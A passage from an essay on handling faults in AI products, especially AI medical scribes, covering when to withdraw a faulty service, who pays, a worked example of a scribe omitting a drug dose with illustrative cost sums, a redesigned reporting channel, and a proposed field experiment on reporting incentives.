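A fault may belong a row higher or lower than the table puts it, depending on who bears the risk and whether withdrawing the product would hurt someone. An adult who understands a danger and faces it alone, as many insulin pump users did, has a stronger claim to keep the product than a company whose software endangers job applicants or patients. Nobody should switch off even a seriously faulty ventilator before its replacement arrives.

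A provider should withdraw a service immediately, before it finishes investigating, when every extra day could cause permanent harm that users can't reliably prevent. If the provider is wrong, users lose a few days of service, which is far easier to make up for than a death from an overdose.

If a provider acts on a single report, a competitor or an angry customer could shut down a product with a convincing false story. The provider should therefore confirm most faults before restricting anything, but for the worst faults it should pause the product first and confirm within hours. Having a substitute ready also makes a mistaken pause much less disruptive.

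Compensation should go to every user who loses the service, whether or not they reported the fault. If only the reporter got it, other users would have reason to resent the reporter, and people might invent faults to collect it. But a provider that has to compensate everyone has a financial reason to delay withdrawing the service. A regulator or a major customer should therefore be able to order the withdrawal, and providers could insure against the cost.

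The EU's duty to suspend high-risk systems leaves hospitals much less room for this kind of graded response, even where restricting one function would make the system safe. In those cases, hospitals can best maintain service by using a substitute they arranged in advance.

### A missing dose, from discovery to remedy

A family doctor and the nine others at her clinic all use an AI scribe. She notices that one patient's draft note names a blood-pressure drug but leaves out the dose. A colleague who renews the prescription next month could choose the wrong dose.

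She has reasons to like the scribe. JMIR describes a Canadian geriatrician, Nihal Haque, who gets home to his family 30 minutes earlier because of his scribe. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of 23 studies found a moderate average reduction in documentation work, but the results varied widely between studies and the methods were generally weak.

She is also used to errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who used these tools, 44% of users said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. Some are funny, as when a Dutch scribe described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* turned the heart drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun".

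With an ordinary reporting channel, the doctor types the missing dose into the note in a few seconds, signs it, and calls in the next patient without reporting the error. The feedback button would send the whole consultation to the supplier. The clinic's policy is also to suspend any software that someone reports as unsafe, and the last suspension lasted four weeks.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the scribe saves her 30 minutes a day. Losing it for 20 working days during a repair would take 600 minutes of her time. She values the repair at 400 minutes, mostly because she cares about her patients, and thinks there is a 50% chance that her report will lead to one. To her, the effort and exposure of reporting are as bad as losing another 20 minutes. Reporting is therefore worth 0.5 × (400 − 600) − 20 = −120 minutes to her.

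A redesigned channel would handle the same fault like this:

1. The scribe asks her, as it does after one note in 50, whether any medicine or dose is missing. She ticks "dose missing".
2. She highlights the line in the note and the sentence in the transcript where she gave the dose. The form removes the patient's name and shows her what it will send.
3. The clinic's safety lead checks the excerpt against the recording and confirms the fault the next day.
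4. The clinic turns off the medication section for all ten doctors. They type the medicines themselves, and the software won't let them sign a note with an empty dose field.
5. The supplier warns other clinics, and staff search earlier notes for medicines without doses.
6. The supplier repairs the fault, and an outside tester runs recorded consultations through the new version. The clinic turns the section back on and tells the doctor what changed.

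Typing the medicines takes her five minutes a day, so over four weeks she loses 100 minutes instead of 600. If the excerpt and the shorter form cut effort and exposure to 5, reporting is worth 0.5 × (400 − 100) − 5 = +145. Most of the improvement comes from keeping the rest of the scribe running, since with the better form alone, reporting would still be worth −105.

The direct question in the first step appears after only one note in 50, so it will miss most individual faults. Over a few months, it should still show roughly how often doses go missing, at least in the notes where doctors notice the omission. She can also use the form at any other time.

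Automated checks could help but wouldn't replace her. If 10 notes in 1,000 lacked a dose, a check as good as the better method in Fox and colleagues' benchmark would find about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 61 others. A check that looked only for doses might do better, since the benchmark covered many kinds of omissions. However, the benchmark's thresholds didn't carry over to notes from real products.

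The redesign has drawbacks. The clinic has to keep recordings long enough for the safety lead to check them, which patients may not like. It could delete them after two weeks unless someone has filed a report. A tired doctor might enter a guess in a compulsory dose field. The Auditor General recommended that Ontario make doctors confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note, but doctors who tick a box 30 times a day may soon tick it without reviewing the note.

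The supplier should pay for the repair and the outside test, and refund part of the fee while the section is switched off. The clinic pays for the safety lead's time.

If the scribe had written a wrong dose instead of leaving a gap, the clinic should turn off the medication section without waiting for anyone to confirm the fault. A blank is fairly easy to notice, but half the right dose of paracetamol looks like a complete prescription. If the scribe also sent prescriptions to a pharmacy automatically, the clinic should disconnect it from the pharmacy immediately and go back to prescribing by hand.

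### Testing whether a promise brings in reports

The sums above assume that people respond to L, and a field experiment could test that. A scribe supplier could recruit several hundred clinics that use the same product and reporting form. It would promise a randomly chosen half that anyone who reports a fault will keep a working scribe during the repair. The others would get a reminder of the same length about how to report, because any message about reporting might prompt a few reports.

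The supplier should randomise whole clinics, since doctors in the same building talk to each other and share the remedy. It also has to keep its promise. To be fair to the second group, the supplier could extend the promise to them after six months.

Researchers need to know which faults the doctors saw, not just how many they reported, because one group might have more faults. They can learn this from the scribe's edit history. If the draft lacks a dose and the signed note contains one, the doctor almost certainly noticed the omission. The main outcome would be the share of these corrected omissions that doctors reported.

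Reviewers who don't know which group a clinic is in should also compare a random sample of recordings with the notes, with patients' consent. They would find omissions that doctors missed, and could check whether the promise had made doctors read their drafts more carefully, which would change the mix of faults each group noticed.

The study would need about 1,060 corrected omissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between doctors reporting 5% of them without the promise and 8% with it. Doctors in the same clinic tend to behave alike, which could easily double that number. At one corrected omission per 100 notes, the doubled number would require roughly 424,000 notes across both groups, more than eight times as many appointments as Dai and colleagues studied. A large supplier could manage this, and software could compare the drafts with the signed notes before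 people checked a sample.

A clear increase in reports from the group given the promise would be good evidence that some doctors had been withholding them. No increase would be harder to interpret, because doctors might not have read or believed the promise. The study should end with a short survey on what doctors thought would happen to the scribe if they reported a fault.

If the reviewers discover a dangerous fault halfway through, they should immediately tell the supplier and every clinic in both groups, even if the warning makes the rest of the data useless.
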